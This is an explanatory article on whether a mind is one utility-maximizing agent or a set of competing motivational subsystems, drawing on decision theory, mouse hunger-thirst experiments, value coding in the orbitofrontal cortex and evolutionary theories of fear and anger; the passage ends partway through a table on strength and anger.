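# Competing motivational subsystems and bargaining among internal interests

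## What it would mean for a mind to be one agent or several

Writers in psychology, economics, biology and philosophy have long proposed that a mind consists of several systems with different goals, and that behaviour results from their competition, bargaining or coordination. In the rival view, standard in economics, a person or an animal is a single chooser with one set of preferences. The two views explain ordinary things such as dieting, drinking and self-deception differently, and they lead to different expectations about what kind of mind natural selection tends to produce.

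Some people on diets lock the refrigerator before they go to bed. The economist Steven Landsburg counts this among the mysteries of the universe, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Why Everyone (Else) is a Hypocrite* (2011). The lock is puzzling if the dieter is a single agent with settled preferences, because it is unnecessary if she doesn't want to eat at midnight and stops her getting what she wants if she does.

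The habit is just as odd for anyone who expects strong selection to produce consistent choosers, since an animal that works against itself wastes effort that a rival could spend on offspring. Jimenez Gomez (2023) puts the puzzle in terms of self-control. It predicts college grades better than IQ or SAT scores do, and people who have more of it are healthier, wealthier and less prone to alcohol abuse. If it is so useful, why did evolution leave people short of it? (Grades and wealth are not offspring, so the puzzle is a little weaker than it looks.)

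Landsburg's own answer still assumes a single chooser. According to Econlib (2007), he argues that a midnight snacker gets most of the pleasure while a spouse shares the downsides, so a visible taste for self-control makes someone a better prospect as a mate, and the lock is a way to advertise it. The Econlib blogger found this baffling, and it doesn't easily explain a dieter who lives alone and tells nobody. The psychologist Robert Kurzban (2011) drops the single chooser. He quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who insists that if a community of computers lives in his head, "there had also better be somebody who is in charge", and replies that he does not know what Fodor means by "somebody".

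Plato divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite because people often want a thing and reject it at the same time. His example was Leontius, who longed to look at a pile of corpses, was disgusted by the longing, and finally looked while cursing his own eyes. In the twentieth century Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, proposed in *The Society of Mind* that a mind is made of small processes, none of which has a mind of its own. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, thinks the strength of Plato's argument depends on what one means by a self. Several personas (personalities or sets of commitments) can conflict within one person even though a single substrate produces them all.

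### The single chooser, defined

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices an observer can describe as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. The scale comes from which gambles the agent is willing to take. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has value 0 and Cardiff has value 1, Bangkok must have value 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

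John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a scale exists exactly when an agent's preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. Continuity (roughly, no outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it is never worth taking) matters little for what follows, but the other three conditions are important, as is consistency over time, which an agent needs to keep the same scale from one choice to the next.

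*Completeness* holds when, for any two options, the agent prefers one or rates them exactly equal. Someone torn between teaching and nursing may neither prefer one nor rate them equal. She would still be torn if teaching paid slightly more, which could not happen if she had rated the two jobs exactly equal. Some economists avoid this problem by defining preference as whatever a person chooses, so that completeness holds automatically. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and on that view her preferences are incomplete.

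*Transitivity* holds when an agent that ranks B above A and C above B also ranks C above A. A car buyer who attends to whichever feature stands out can violate transitivity by preferring B to A for speed, C to B for safety, and A to C for looks. She will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, ending up with her original car and less money. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

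*Independence* holds when anything two gambles have in common makes no difference to which one the agent prefers. People break it when they pay over the odds for certainty. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case in the 1950s, and one version of it uses a hundred numbered tickets, one of which wins:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
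| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take L2 over L1 because it is safe, and L3 over L4 because both are long shots and L3 pays more. If u(x) is the value of a prize x, taking L2 over L1 means that 0.34u(2,400) is greater than 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0), after we cancel the shared last column. Taking L3 over L4 means the reverse, so no assignment of values to the three prizes satisfies both.

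*Consistency over time* holds when the agent later does what it now plans to do, unless it learns something new. The locked refrigerator is a violation, and so is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects the sirens' song to change his mind. Being tied up is wise given what he foresees, but over the whole voyage he does worse than if he had sailed past unbound and avoided the humiliation.

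In *Decision Theory*, Lara Buchak distinguishes two things philosophers use this mathematics to study, how people ought to act and what their actions reveal about their minds. The second is the one that matters for counting agents. Whether or not the car buyer is foolish, her choices are evidence that they don't come from a single ranking of the three cars.

### Words for the parts

A module is a mental mechanism specialized for some function, with limited access to information held by other mechanisms. It need not involve desire; a mechanism that detects edges in the visual field is a module. An interest, as the psychiatrist George Ainslie uses the term, is a set of learned behaviours that are aimed at one kind of reward and persist by obtaining it. The routines a person develops around drinking could form one.

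A subagent is a part of a larger system that an observer can usefully describe as having its own preferences. The economist Tyler Cowen's *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* describes a literature in which a long-run, rational self and a short-run, impulsive self compete for control of one person. Such models can be useful even if neither self has a location in the brain. A coalition is a system whose parts keep separate goals and make choices by agreement, voting or bargaining.

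### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls the mind a committee may mean that the brain has parts that do different jobs (specialization), that those parts have goals that cannot all be met at once (conflict), or that the choices of the whole system fit no single utility function (incoherence). People often wrongly treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

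Modules can specialize without being in conflict. The parts of the visual system that register colour and motion do different work, and neither has anything to gain at the other's expense. Poor communication between modules doesn't imply conflict either. Two departments of a firm that never communicate may duplicate work and spoil each other's plans even though both want the firm to prosper.

Interests can conflict without making the resulting choices incoherent. Suppose a couple are looking for a flat. He cares about light and she cares about rent, each gives every flat a score, and they always take the flat with the highest weighted total. They may disagree at every viewing, yet their joint choices are complete and transitive. If each partner's scores are utilities in the sense above, and the weights never change, the household is an expected-utility maximizer. Some models of individual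 choice similarly build one person's overall ranking out of separate rankings for each thing she values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result is compatible with expected-utility theory under certain assumptions. If the couple's weights shift with who is more tired that day, their choices can become inconsistent. There are exact theorems about which ways of combining utilities keep choices coherent.

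A single valuing mechanism can also produce conflicting choices. If it discounts delayed rewards along the wrong curve (hyperbolic discounting is the best-known candidate), it will rank the diet higher at noon and the cake higher at midnight. Locking the refrigerator to avoid eating the cake is therefore good evidence of incoherence over time, but on its own it is rather poor evidence of conflict between parts.

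### One evolutionary purpose, many motives

Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but an animal shaped by this one criterion need not have only one aim. Its aims depend on the mechanisms that selection has left inside it. Biologists distinguish ultimate explanations (what advantage made a trait spread) from proximate explanations (what mechanism produces the behaviour now).

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day, mainly in response to light. The behaviour probably spread because of a benefit that goes along with light, such as escape from predators. A plankton can get the whole benefit without representing a predator, let alone its own reproductive success. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and the evolutionary explanation concerns the queen's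 offspring, but the bee is just responding to its hormones.

*Landsburg and Aquinas on Junk Food, Law, and Flexibility* (2005) reprints part of a thought experiment by Landsburg that also distinguishes a designer's aim from the desires of the people designed. God wants people to be fruitful and multiply, but can act only once, by choosing their permanent preferences. People who routinely forgot to eat would be disastrous for this aim. The obvious remedy is to give them an appetite, which is a desire for food and makes no reference to reproduction. The same reasoning explains fear, and perhaps pride. When the only food in sight is next to a predator, hunger and fear conflict, even though both exist because they helped ancestors to reproduce.

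Okasha calls what holds an organism together "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. In one of his examples of this unity breaking down, a liver fluke inside an ant makes the ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke needs a sheep to complete its life cycle, so two evolutionary purposes conflict in one body. A dieter's struggle may involve no such conflict, and Okasha claims no direct connection between biological unity and the unity of a human mind.

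The distinction helps explain the locked refrigerator, though less than its users sometimes suppose. According to the Times Higher Education review, human ancestors faced periodic starvation, so they benefited from eating all the sweet and fatty food they could find, and the mechanisms behind eating have no connection to those that learn about long-term health. The history of starvation explains why people overeat when their refrigerators are full, but not why they would lock them. A unified chooser whose appetite was too strong for modern conditions would eat at midnight and have no wish to prevent it. A dieter who locks the refrigerator must value the food differently at different times or in different mechanisms, and the claim about unconnected modules supplies this part of the explanation.

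In the reviewer's account, Kurzban argues that selection would leave the mechanisms unconnected for the sake of speed, since specialized mechanisms can run in parallel while one general device would have to do its calculations in sequence. But an animal that goes round in circles wastes energy, so there is also a steady pressure towards consistency. The theory of choice does not determine how the two pressures balance.

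### When either description is empty

Both descriptions have a serious weakness, which is that a determined enough theorist can make either of them true of anything.

Any creature can be described as a single agent that maximizes utility perfectly. This only requires a utility function over complete histories of the world, including the creature's own movements, that assigns 1 to whatever the creature actually does at each moment, given everything that went before, and 0 to anything else it might have done. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the problem with a creature that merely twitches. A milder form of the trick works for the car buyer. If car A next to a faster car counts as a different option from car A next to an uglier one, her preferences no longer form a cycle, and nobody can show that they are inconsistent.

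Almost any system can be described as several agents as easily as one. A theorist could describe a thermostat as a compromise between an agent that wants warmth and an agent that wants cold, or a falling leaf as a compromise between gravity and wind, each treated as an agent. When a person does something that the existing agents don't explain, the theorist can add another.

A description of preferences avoids being empty partly by being shorter than the record of choices it replaces. Twenty dishes make 190 pairs, so a full record of which dish a diner picks from each pair has 190 entries. If her preferences are complete and transitive, a ranking of the twenty dishes can replace that record. If they also meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, twenty numbers determine her choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over the dishes. The twitching creature's utility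 function is no shorter than the list of its twitches. Some philosophers answer the charge of emptiness by attributing to people the preferences that best balance fit and simplicity. The same standard should apply to committees. Each extra member adds its own preferences and complicates the voting, so it must account for enough behaviour to justify the added complexity.

A good description also predicts choices that nobody used in constructing it. Okasha describes a test of this kind from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive. If the rat was pressing for the reward, it should stop; if it keeps pressing, the pressing was a habit. One could test a supposed subagent the same way. Making its reward unattractive ought to weaken the behaviour credited to it while the rest of the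 animal's behaviour continues.

The committee description also needs parts that someone can identify separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The ant meets this requirement, because a dissection would reveal the fluke. In a mind, the equivalent might be a distinct circuit, a piece of information that one mechanism has and another lacks, or a drug that alters one motive and leaves the others alone. Experiments found that *Portia* spiders follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view, without planning, when they take long detours to prey and lose sight of it on the way. If a rule that simple can look like planning, talk of a "planning self" and an "impulsive self" needs more support than the fact that people find it natural.

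### Five questions

With these distinctions in hand, five questions apply to any mind that seems divided, whether it belongs to a thirsty mouse, a drinker or a computer program:

1. Who are the parties?
2. Why do they disagree?
3. What settles the disagreement? The general name for the answer is an aggregation rule, meaning the procedure that turns the preferences of several parts into one choice, such as a weighted sum, a majority vote or a veto.
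4. Does the result behave like one agent with one utility function?
5. Does selection or training push the parts to merge?

In the refrigerator example, the parties may be two mechanisms in the dieter's brain or the same dieter at ten o'clock and at midnight, and we cannot determine which from the lock alone. They disagree about whether to put eating now ahead of later health. The lock lets the dieter's evening preference override the midnight one. This is precommitment, which means restricting one's own later options so that a later preference cannot take effect. Across the whole night, the dieter's choices are inconsistent over time. People still buy these locks, so any selection pressure on the parties to agree has not fully merged them.

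## A mouse that is both hungry and thirsty

An animal short of both food and water faces about the simplest conflict two motives can have. It can't eat and drink at the same time, and food and water are usually in different places. Aristotle asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck halfway between food and drink. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, and the problem became known as Buridan's ass.

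Hunger and thirst start in different cells. Hunger depends heavily on neurons in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, that produce agouti-related peptide (AgRP). According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, these neurons are mostly quiet in a sated animal and active after food deprivation or long exercise. Switching them on makes even a fed mouse eat. Thirst begins in two small structures that monitor the blood, one of which is the subfornical organ. According to *Neural circuits underlying thirst and fluid homeostasis*, these structures combine signals about the blood's concentration, volume and pressure, and their network then triggers drinking and an appetite for salt.

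Detecting a shortage and pursuing what would relieve it are separate steps. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* compared two groups of neurons as mice set out for food and reached it. The activity of AgRP neurons fitted a model of need, while the activity of a group in the lateral hypothalamus fitted a model of motivation. So hunger alone has at least two stages, and a competing need could interfere at either.

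### Buridan's assay

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, recreated the philosophers' problem in a laboratory. They limited the food and water of 15 mice, held each mouse's head still, and placed two spouts at equal distances from its mouth. One spout gave water, and the other gave liquid food, salted so that it would do little to relieve thirst. One odour, the "go" odour, signalled that both rewards were available, and another signalled that neither was. The mouse's first lick after the "go" odour determined which reward it got. Each reward was a drop of about five microlitres, so a mouse made hundreds of choices in a session before it had had enough of both.

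The mice made long runs of the same choice and then switched abruptly. They did not satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, serve the greater need until the two were level and then alternate, or choose at random each time. The run lengths fitted a process with a constant chance of stopping after each choice, about 6 per cent, which gives an average run of about sixteen choices. When the two needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time.

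Thirstier mice chose water more often, but the previous choice predicted the next one better than the needs did. The repeat rate generally stayed above 80 per cent, even when the other need was greater. Saving effort doesn't explain this repetition, because mice that moved freely showed the same pattern even though they had to cross a chamber to collect each reward and passed midway between food and water every time.

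There is some circularity in how the team measured need. They defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as the amount of water it would go on to collect before it stopped, and hunger likewise, so the measure comes from the same choices it helps to explain. Their stimulation experiment avoids this problem. They made thirst-sensing neurons in the subfornical organ responsive to light and switched them on for ten seconds at a time. Sated mice began to drink and hungry mice left food for water, but only in some of the bursts. When a mouse did switch, it tended to go on choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. (Each version used only two mice, though with more than sixty bursts.)

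Richman and colleagues also recorded from seven mice with four probes at once, covering 1,536 recording sites between the frontal cortex and the midbrain. They focused on the second before each odour, when the mouse could not know whether a reward was coming. About 20 per cent of the neurons already carried information about what the mouse would choose, and their combined activity predicted the choice with high accuracy. These neurons were spread over many regions, with more of the information in the hypothalamus and midbrain than in the cortex.

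Two findings suggest that this activity was not just left over from the last reward. The prediction worked about as well after trials without a reward, and it got worse just before a switch, when any leftover activity should have been as strong as ever. On this account, the mouse has settled on food or water before it is offered either.

### A surface with two basins

To explain the runs, the team modelled the state of the relevant neurons as a ball on an uneven surface. One basin corresponds to seeking food and another to seeking water, and the rest of the surface to doing neither. The ball's movement obeys an equation that physicists use for a particle jostled by water molecules:

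dx = −a∇U dt + b dW

Here x is the ball's position, U is the height of the surface, ∇U is its slope, and dW is a random kick. The constants a and b set how strongly the slope and the kicks move the ball. Hunger deepens the food basin and eating makes it shallower. Thirst and drinking do the same to the water basin. The ball's position when the odour arrives determines which way the mouse licks.

The ball usually stays in its basin, which produces the runs. Occasionally a series of kicks carries it over the ridge, and the mouse switches spouts even though its needs have hardly changed. The mouse would flit between the spouts if there were too much noise and would never leave one if there were too little.

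Richman and colleagues fitted three numbers to the choices: a, b and a weight for hunger and thirst relative to all other needs. They then simulated the full set of 22 sessions 128 times. The simulations reproduced the lengths of the runs, but that is expected of a model fitted to the choices, so its further predictions are better evidence. The model predicts that a mouse kept waiting is more likely to switch, because the ball has longer to wander. Mice did switch more often after longer waits, although the model accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation. The model also predicts that stimulating thirst neurons should shift the brain's state even when there is nothing to lick. When the spouts and odours were removed, activity moved towards the water side in some bursts but not others, then drifted slowly back.

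The recordings revealed no region that controlled the switches, and a model in which an outside signal forced the switches fitted the data worse. The experiment therefore doesn't support Fodor's idea of "somebody who is in charge." But the probes sampled only a small fraction of the brain, so they could have missed a controller.

### Mutual inhibition

The model does not specify what wiring produces the basins. One arrangement that would produce them is mutual inhibition, in which hunger neurons and thirst neurons suppress each other.

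Suppose hunger supplies an input of 10 to one group of neurons and thirst supplies 8 to another. Each group's activity equals its input minus some multiple of the other group's activity, with a floor at zero. If the multiple is one half, the hunger group settles at 8 and the thirst group at 4, so both stay active. If the multiple is 2, only one group stays active. Hunger activity of 10 keeps the thirst group at zero, because 8 − 20 is negative, and thirst activity of 8 keeps the hunger group at zero, because 10 − 16 is negative. Both outcomes are stable, and the groups' initial activity determines which one occurs.

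Neuroscientists call an arrangement that leaves only one group active "winner-take-all." It suits a body that can do only one thing at a time, since a mouse that licked halfway between two spouts would get nothing. The stronger need does not always win. In the example, thirst can stay in control with an input of 8 against hunger's 10, and once hunger has won, thirst would need an input above 20 to take over without help from noise. Strong mutual inhibition would therefore produce long runs and sudden switches, though Richman and colleagues did not show that it is the cause. They mention chemical signals released across the brain and changes in the strength of connections as other possible causes.

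Better evidence of inhibition comes from conflicts between hunger and fear. *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks* reports that mice exposed to a predator looked for food less and ate less. Danger-responsive cells in another part of the hypothalamus were suppressing their AgRP neurons. When the mice needed calories more, pathways leading out from these neurons revived the search for food despite the threat.

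In *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016) found that hunger could suppress thirst, anxiety, innate fear and social contact in mice, but "often only when food is accessible". That condition makes sense, because ignoring a predator benefits a hungry mouse only if it can get food. The AgRP neurons, which signal hunger, responded both when food appeared and when a mouse investigated another mouse, so their activity reflects more than the state of the stomach.

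Hunger also changes what a mouse will risk. Fed mice that have learned to expect a mild shock in one chamber spend about a quarter of a trial there, while fasted mice spend more than 40 per cent. *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* found that mice fasted for 24 hours were less anxious than fed mice or mice fasted for 12 hours. Activating AgRP neurons reduced anxiety in fed mice, and silencing them weakened the effect of fasting.

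Whether hunger takes priority over other drives depends on how hungry the animal is, what else is nearby and which hormones are circulating. Neuroscience News' *Leptin Helps Hungry Mice Choose Sex Over Food* describes an experiment in which moderately hungry mice preferred the opposite sex to food and drink when researchers stimulated their brains with leptin, a hormone that reduces appetite. Hunger can also override parental care. In work described in Neuroscience News' *Hungry Brain Rewrites Emotional Priorities*, switching on AgRP neurons made sated mice more aggressive towards pups, and silencing them made hungry mice less aggressive. The neurons acted largely through the medial preoptic area, a region important for parenting.

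### A common currency

The brain could also settle a conflict by valuing each option on one scale, a common currency, and taking the option with the higher value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* calls such a scale a central axiom of economic models of choice. If mice chose this way on every trial, they would alternate between food and water once hunger and thirst were level, but Richman's mice did not. Richman's model still puts hunger and thirst on comparable scales, since it compares the depths of two basins. But needs can be comparable in their effects without any neuron dedicated to representing value.

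Many neuroscientists believe such neurons exist, mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. The first evidence came from monkeys choosing between juices. Experimenters inferred from a monkey's choices how much of one juice was worth a given amount of the other, then looked for neurons that tracked these values. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* lists three groups of neurons found this way, which encode the value of an offered juice, the identity of the chosen juice and the value of the chosen juice. These look like the input and output of a comparison. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* casts doubt on a common currency, but it describes human studies in which the same areas responded to money, smells, tastes and attractive faces. In another study it describes, part of the region tracked the exchange rate between money and faces.

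In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain does not use economic values by default. They define an economic value as a single quantity that belongs to an option itself and can be compared across goods of any kind. They argue that computing it is hard and usually unnecessary. Someone choosing between an orange and a car can decide by whether she needs a drink or a journey, without assigning a value to either.

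Simple rules can also explain much of the behavior that economists attribute to values. One rule compares options on a single feature and moves to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Hayden and Niv point out that this rule accounts for the choices people make in Allais's gambles, and for several violations of transitivity, without any calculation of value. They cite the economist Milton Friedman's example of a billiards player who plays as if he had mastered geometry but needn't know any. They propose that animals learn directly which action to take in each situation, instead of learning values.

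They also object that recorded activity that rises with value may reflect attention, vigour or a planned movement, all of which tend to rise with value too. This is a serious problem for correlational evidence, but the defenders have causal evidence as well. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, electrical stimulation experiments causally link the values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex to choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, argue that the region helps compare those values.

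The results of disabling the region are less consistent. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* states its result in its title, though only for one part of the region. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the earlier lesion and inactivation studies as conflicting, and lists several other areas that carry value signals. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, conclude that an animal doesn't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose value it has experienced directly. They favour the view that the region represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict outcomes and their value.

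The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hayden and Niv accept that a brain can calculate values when it has to, and the stimulation results are good evidence that something in orbitofrontal cortex affects choices between juices. Neither point establishes that a mouse between two spouts calculates and compares the values of food and water.

### One maximizer with a changing body

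A mouse that takes food now and water a minute later is not being inconsistent, because its body has changed in between. Economists and biologists account for this by making utility depend on the chooser's state as well as on the option. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, give the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences seem to form a cycle, but she never holds all three in the same state of appetite. The responses of some neurons in the value debate also depend on the animal's state. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes orbitofrontal neurons that respond to an odour associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

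Suppose a mouse's discomfort is the square of its hunger plus the square of its thirst, as in some simulated agents with several bodily needs. With hunger at 3 and thirst at 4, its discomfort is 25. A drink that lowers thirst by one reduces discomfort by 7, and an equal amount of food reduces it by 5, so the mouse drinks. It is now equally hungry and thirsty, and will then alternate between eating and drinking. One utility function accounts for all these choices, even though the mouse has no fixed ranking of food and water.

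Richman's mice did not alternate, so they were not maximizing that function from moment to moment. They could have been maximizing one that depends only on being full and watered at the end of the session, but that function fits any order of drops equally well, so it does not explain the long runs. A theorist could add a bonus for repeating the last choice, but Hayden and Niv warn that such repairs leave the idea of value empty. The surface with two basins is a better account of the individual choices because it explains them with three fitted numbers. The single maximizer is still a reasonable description of a whole session, in which the mouse meets both needs.

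Experiments that appear to show animals being irrational can also involve unnoticed changes in the animals' state. Economists expect a preference between two options to stay the same when an inferior third option is added. They call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives (it concerns sets of options, whereas the independence condition that Allais tested concerns gambles). People often violate it, and researchers had reported that animals do too.

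Schuck-Paim and colleagues offered starlings a large meal after a long wait or a small meal after a short one. Both gave 0.5 units of food per second of waiting. A third option, the decoy, gave half as much per second. In one treatment the decoy was the large meal after a longer wait, and in the other it was an even smaller meal after the short wait. Six birds experienced both treatments. They tended to choose the large meal more often in the treatment with the smaller-meal decoy, even on trials where the decoy was absent (p = 0.06), so the decoy seemed to have changed their preference between the other two meals.

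The small decoy had also left the birds with less food over a session. When the researchers gave another six birds extra food to make up the difference, the effect of the decoy disappeared (p = 0.68). In a separate test without a decoy, varying only how much the birds ate shifted their preference in the same direction (p < 0.01). Hungrier birds more strongly preferred the large meal, which gave more food per hour once the fixed 60-second gap between trials was counted. Groups of six are too small to rule out a slight direct effect of the decoy, but hunger probably explains most of the apparent irrationality.

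Other odd choices persist under this sort of control, but may still come from mechanisms that work well outside the laboratory. *Irrational choice and the value of information* examines a procedure in which starlings choose poorly because information that would normally help them is useless. It concludes that the birds' psychology is adapted to a world where information changes what an animal does next.

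Merging hunger and thirst into one drive would give a mouse no evolutionary advantage. Both drives help the same animal survive, so permanently suppressing either one would not benefit it. A mouse that sensed only a general need also could not tell whether to eat or drink.

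## Fear and anger as programs that coordinate the rest

An animal that notices a predator has to change many things at once, from its hearing to its heartbeat, and the mechanisms can interfere with one another. *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2000) gives the example of sleep. Tiredness activates the mechanisms for sleep, and the sight of a stalking lion activates those for escape. The two require opposite actions and bodily states, so an animal that activated both at once would neither rest nor get away.

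The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby propose that emotions evolved to prevent this kind of interference. In their theory, an emotion is a *superordinate program*, a mechanism that detects a particular kind of situation, switches some of the mind's other mechanisms on and others off, and adjusts the settings of those still running. As Sznycer (2017) restates in *Adaptationism carves emotions at their functional joints*, such programs are needed because a mechanism that is good at solving one problem may be useless or harmful if activated during another.

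Specialized programs, such as those for sleep and escape, clash because each evolved to solve its own problem. They don't serve rival interests, since they all help the same animal survive.

Cosmides and Tooby expect selection to produce an emotion only for situations that meet five conditions. The situation came up often among our ancestors, had a reliable structure, and could be recognized from cues. Mistakes in it harmed survival or reproduction, and mental mechanisms would have interfered with each other if nothing had coordinated them. Cosmides and Tooby expect people to feel nothing in particular where there was no interference. This prediction is hard to test, because a researcher would have to establish which mechanisms interfere without using people's feelings as a guide.

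Mutual inhibition could settle a contest between hunger and thirst, but a mind with many mechanisms may need something more. Ten mechanisms with two settings each can be in 1,024 combinations, and probably only a few of these would help against a lion. Direct inhibition would need a suitable connection between each of the 45 pairs, and a connection that suited fleeing might be wrong for hiding. If there were a program for each situation, each program would need only ten connections, one to each mechanism. This makes the theory plausible, but it is not evidence that brains are wired that way.

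Cosmides and Tooby describe an emotion program as directing other programs much as one computer program launches others. It has a fixed structure with some adjustable settings, and it follows that structure even when the result is bad for the person who has it. They therefore reject the comparison to the "somebody" whom Fodor wanted to find in his head, an inner person who would survey the scene and freely choose what to do.

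### Alone at night

Cosmides and Tooby illustrate the theory with someone alone at night who notices signs that a person or animal may be following them. They describe changes in ten systems.

Perception changes first, so the person hears creaks and rustles that would normally go unnoticed and needs less evidence before reacting to them as a threat. Goals change too, with safety becoming far more important while hunger, thirst, pain and any interest in charming a potential mate or practising a new skill fade. Planning narrows to the present. The person also starts looking for different information, such as where the baby is, who nearby could help, and which spot has a better view.

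The person's categories also shift. A familiar path becomes "dangerous", and a hallway closet or the branches of a tree become places to hide. The person tries to remember relevant details, such as where that climbable tree was, or whether an enemy and his friend gave them furtive looks when they last met. They also make specialized inferences, for example that a lion whose eyes have pointed their way knows where they are, which may determine whether they freeze or bolt. Communication changes too, and depending on the circumstances, the person gives an alarm cry or becomes unable to speak.

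Meanwhile, blood leaves the digestive tract, adrenalin rises, and the heart speeds up or slows down depending on whether the situation calls for running or keeping still. Rules for action make hiding, flight, self-defence or immobility more likely. Learning systems are also ready, and a real ambush may change the person's fear responses for life.

Cosmides and Tooby define the emotion by this whole configuration. They think a person can be in it without feeling afraid, and that the everyday word "fear" may cover several distinct programs.

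A perfectly consistent chooser would also lower the threshold for reacting to noises at night, even though this looks like nervousness. Suppose that ignoring a real predator is 100 times as bad as running from nothing. Running is then worthwhile whenever the odds of a predator are better than 1 to 100. If the odds by day are 1 to 10,000, a noise justifies running only if it is at least 100 times as likely when a predator is there as when none is. If the odds at night are 1 to 1,000, a noise that is ten times as likely is enough. The threshold changes because a predator is more likely at night, while the person's values stay the same.

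Hunger doesn't always give way to danger, however, since a mouse that needs calories badly enough will look for food despite a predator. So superordinate programs still need some rule for when two of them are active at once. That rule might be another program, or a contest like the one that decides between hunger and thirst.

### Anger as a way of bargaining

Fear coordinates a response to danger. In *Formidability and the logic of human anger*, Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009) propose that anger coordinates a response to being undervalued. They call this the recalibrational theory because it holds that anger functions to reset how much weight another person gives to one's welfare. *Grammar of Anger* (Sell, 2017) traces this theory to bargaining and game theory, in which an organism has two basic ways to get better treatment, threatening harm and making its cooperation conditional. In the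 recalibrational theory, anger coordinates processes within a person, but the bargaining is with other people.

The weight in question is called the welfare trade-off ratio, or WTR. In the formula that Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, use, one person helps another when

WTR × b > c

where b is the benefit to the other person and c is the cost to the helper. Someone with a WTR of 0.5 towards a friend will give up anything worth less than 5 to provide the friend with something worth 10.

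The same reasoning applies to harm. A person will harm a friend only when the gain is greater than the person's WTR times the harm. The friend can therefore infer from the act that the offender's WTR is lower than the gain divided by the harm.

*Anger*, by the Center for Evolutionary Psychology (CEP), the Santa Barbara research group where the theory developed, uses the example of a ruined silk scarf. Say that losing the scarf is a harm of 10 to its owner. If a friend ruined it by using it as a tourniquet to save a child's life, a gain of perhaps 10,000, her WTR must be below 1,000, which is true of everyone. If she ruined it by wiping ketchup off her face to avoid reaching for a napkin, a gain of 0.1, her WTR must be below 0.01. The harm is the same in both cases, but only the second shows that she hardly cares about the owner.

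By this reasoning, a victim should be angrier when the harm is greater, when the offender gained less from it, and when the offender picked the victim deliberately. Deliberate choice matters because harm that falls on someone at random is weak evidence of how much the offender values that person.

The second prediction is the most informative because equity theory implies the opposite. If anger is a reaction to unfair shares, a victim should be angrier when the offender gains more from the same harm. In experiments with imagined conflicts in the United States, Australia, Romania, India and Turkey, and among the Shuar of Ecuador, people reported less anger when the offender gained more. Righi and Silva Júnior repeated the experiments with 225 people in Brazil, three-quarters of them women, and the results were again as predicted, with moderate to large effects. Of the three antisocial personality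 traits they also measured, only narcissism predicted how angry people would be, and only when the offender had targeted the victim on purpose.

These results support the claim about what triggers anger. But participants were reporting what they would feel about a story, and they could give the same answers by working out what a reasonable victim would resent.

### Do stronger men get angry more easily?

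Anger should pay off more often for people who can do more harm or provide more benefit. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides therefore predicted that stronger men and more attractive women would anger more readily and feel entitled to better treatment. Their first sample was 62 men with an average age of about 21. Their second was 125 men and 156 women, mostly students of a similar age. *Do Individuals Calibrate their Personalities to their Physical Characteristics?* (2012), a master's thesis from the University of Edinburgh, reports these correlations:

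| | Lifting strength (62 men) | Flexed biceps (62 men) | Self-rated attractiveness (156 women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proneness to anger | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| History of fighting | 0.47 | 0.47 | not significant |
| Belief that personal aggression is useful | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

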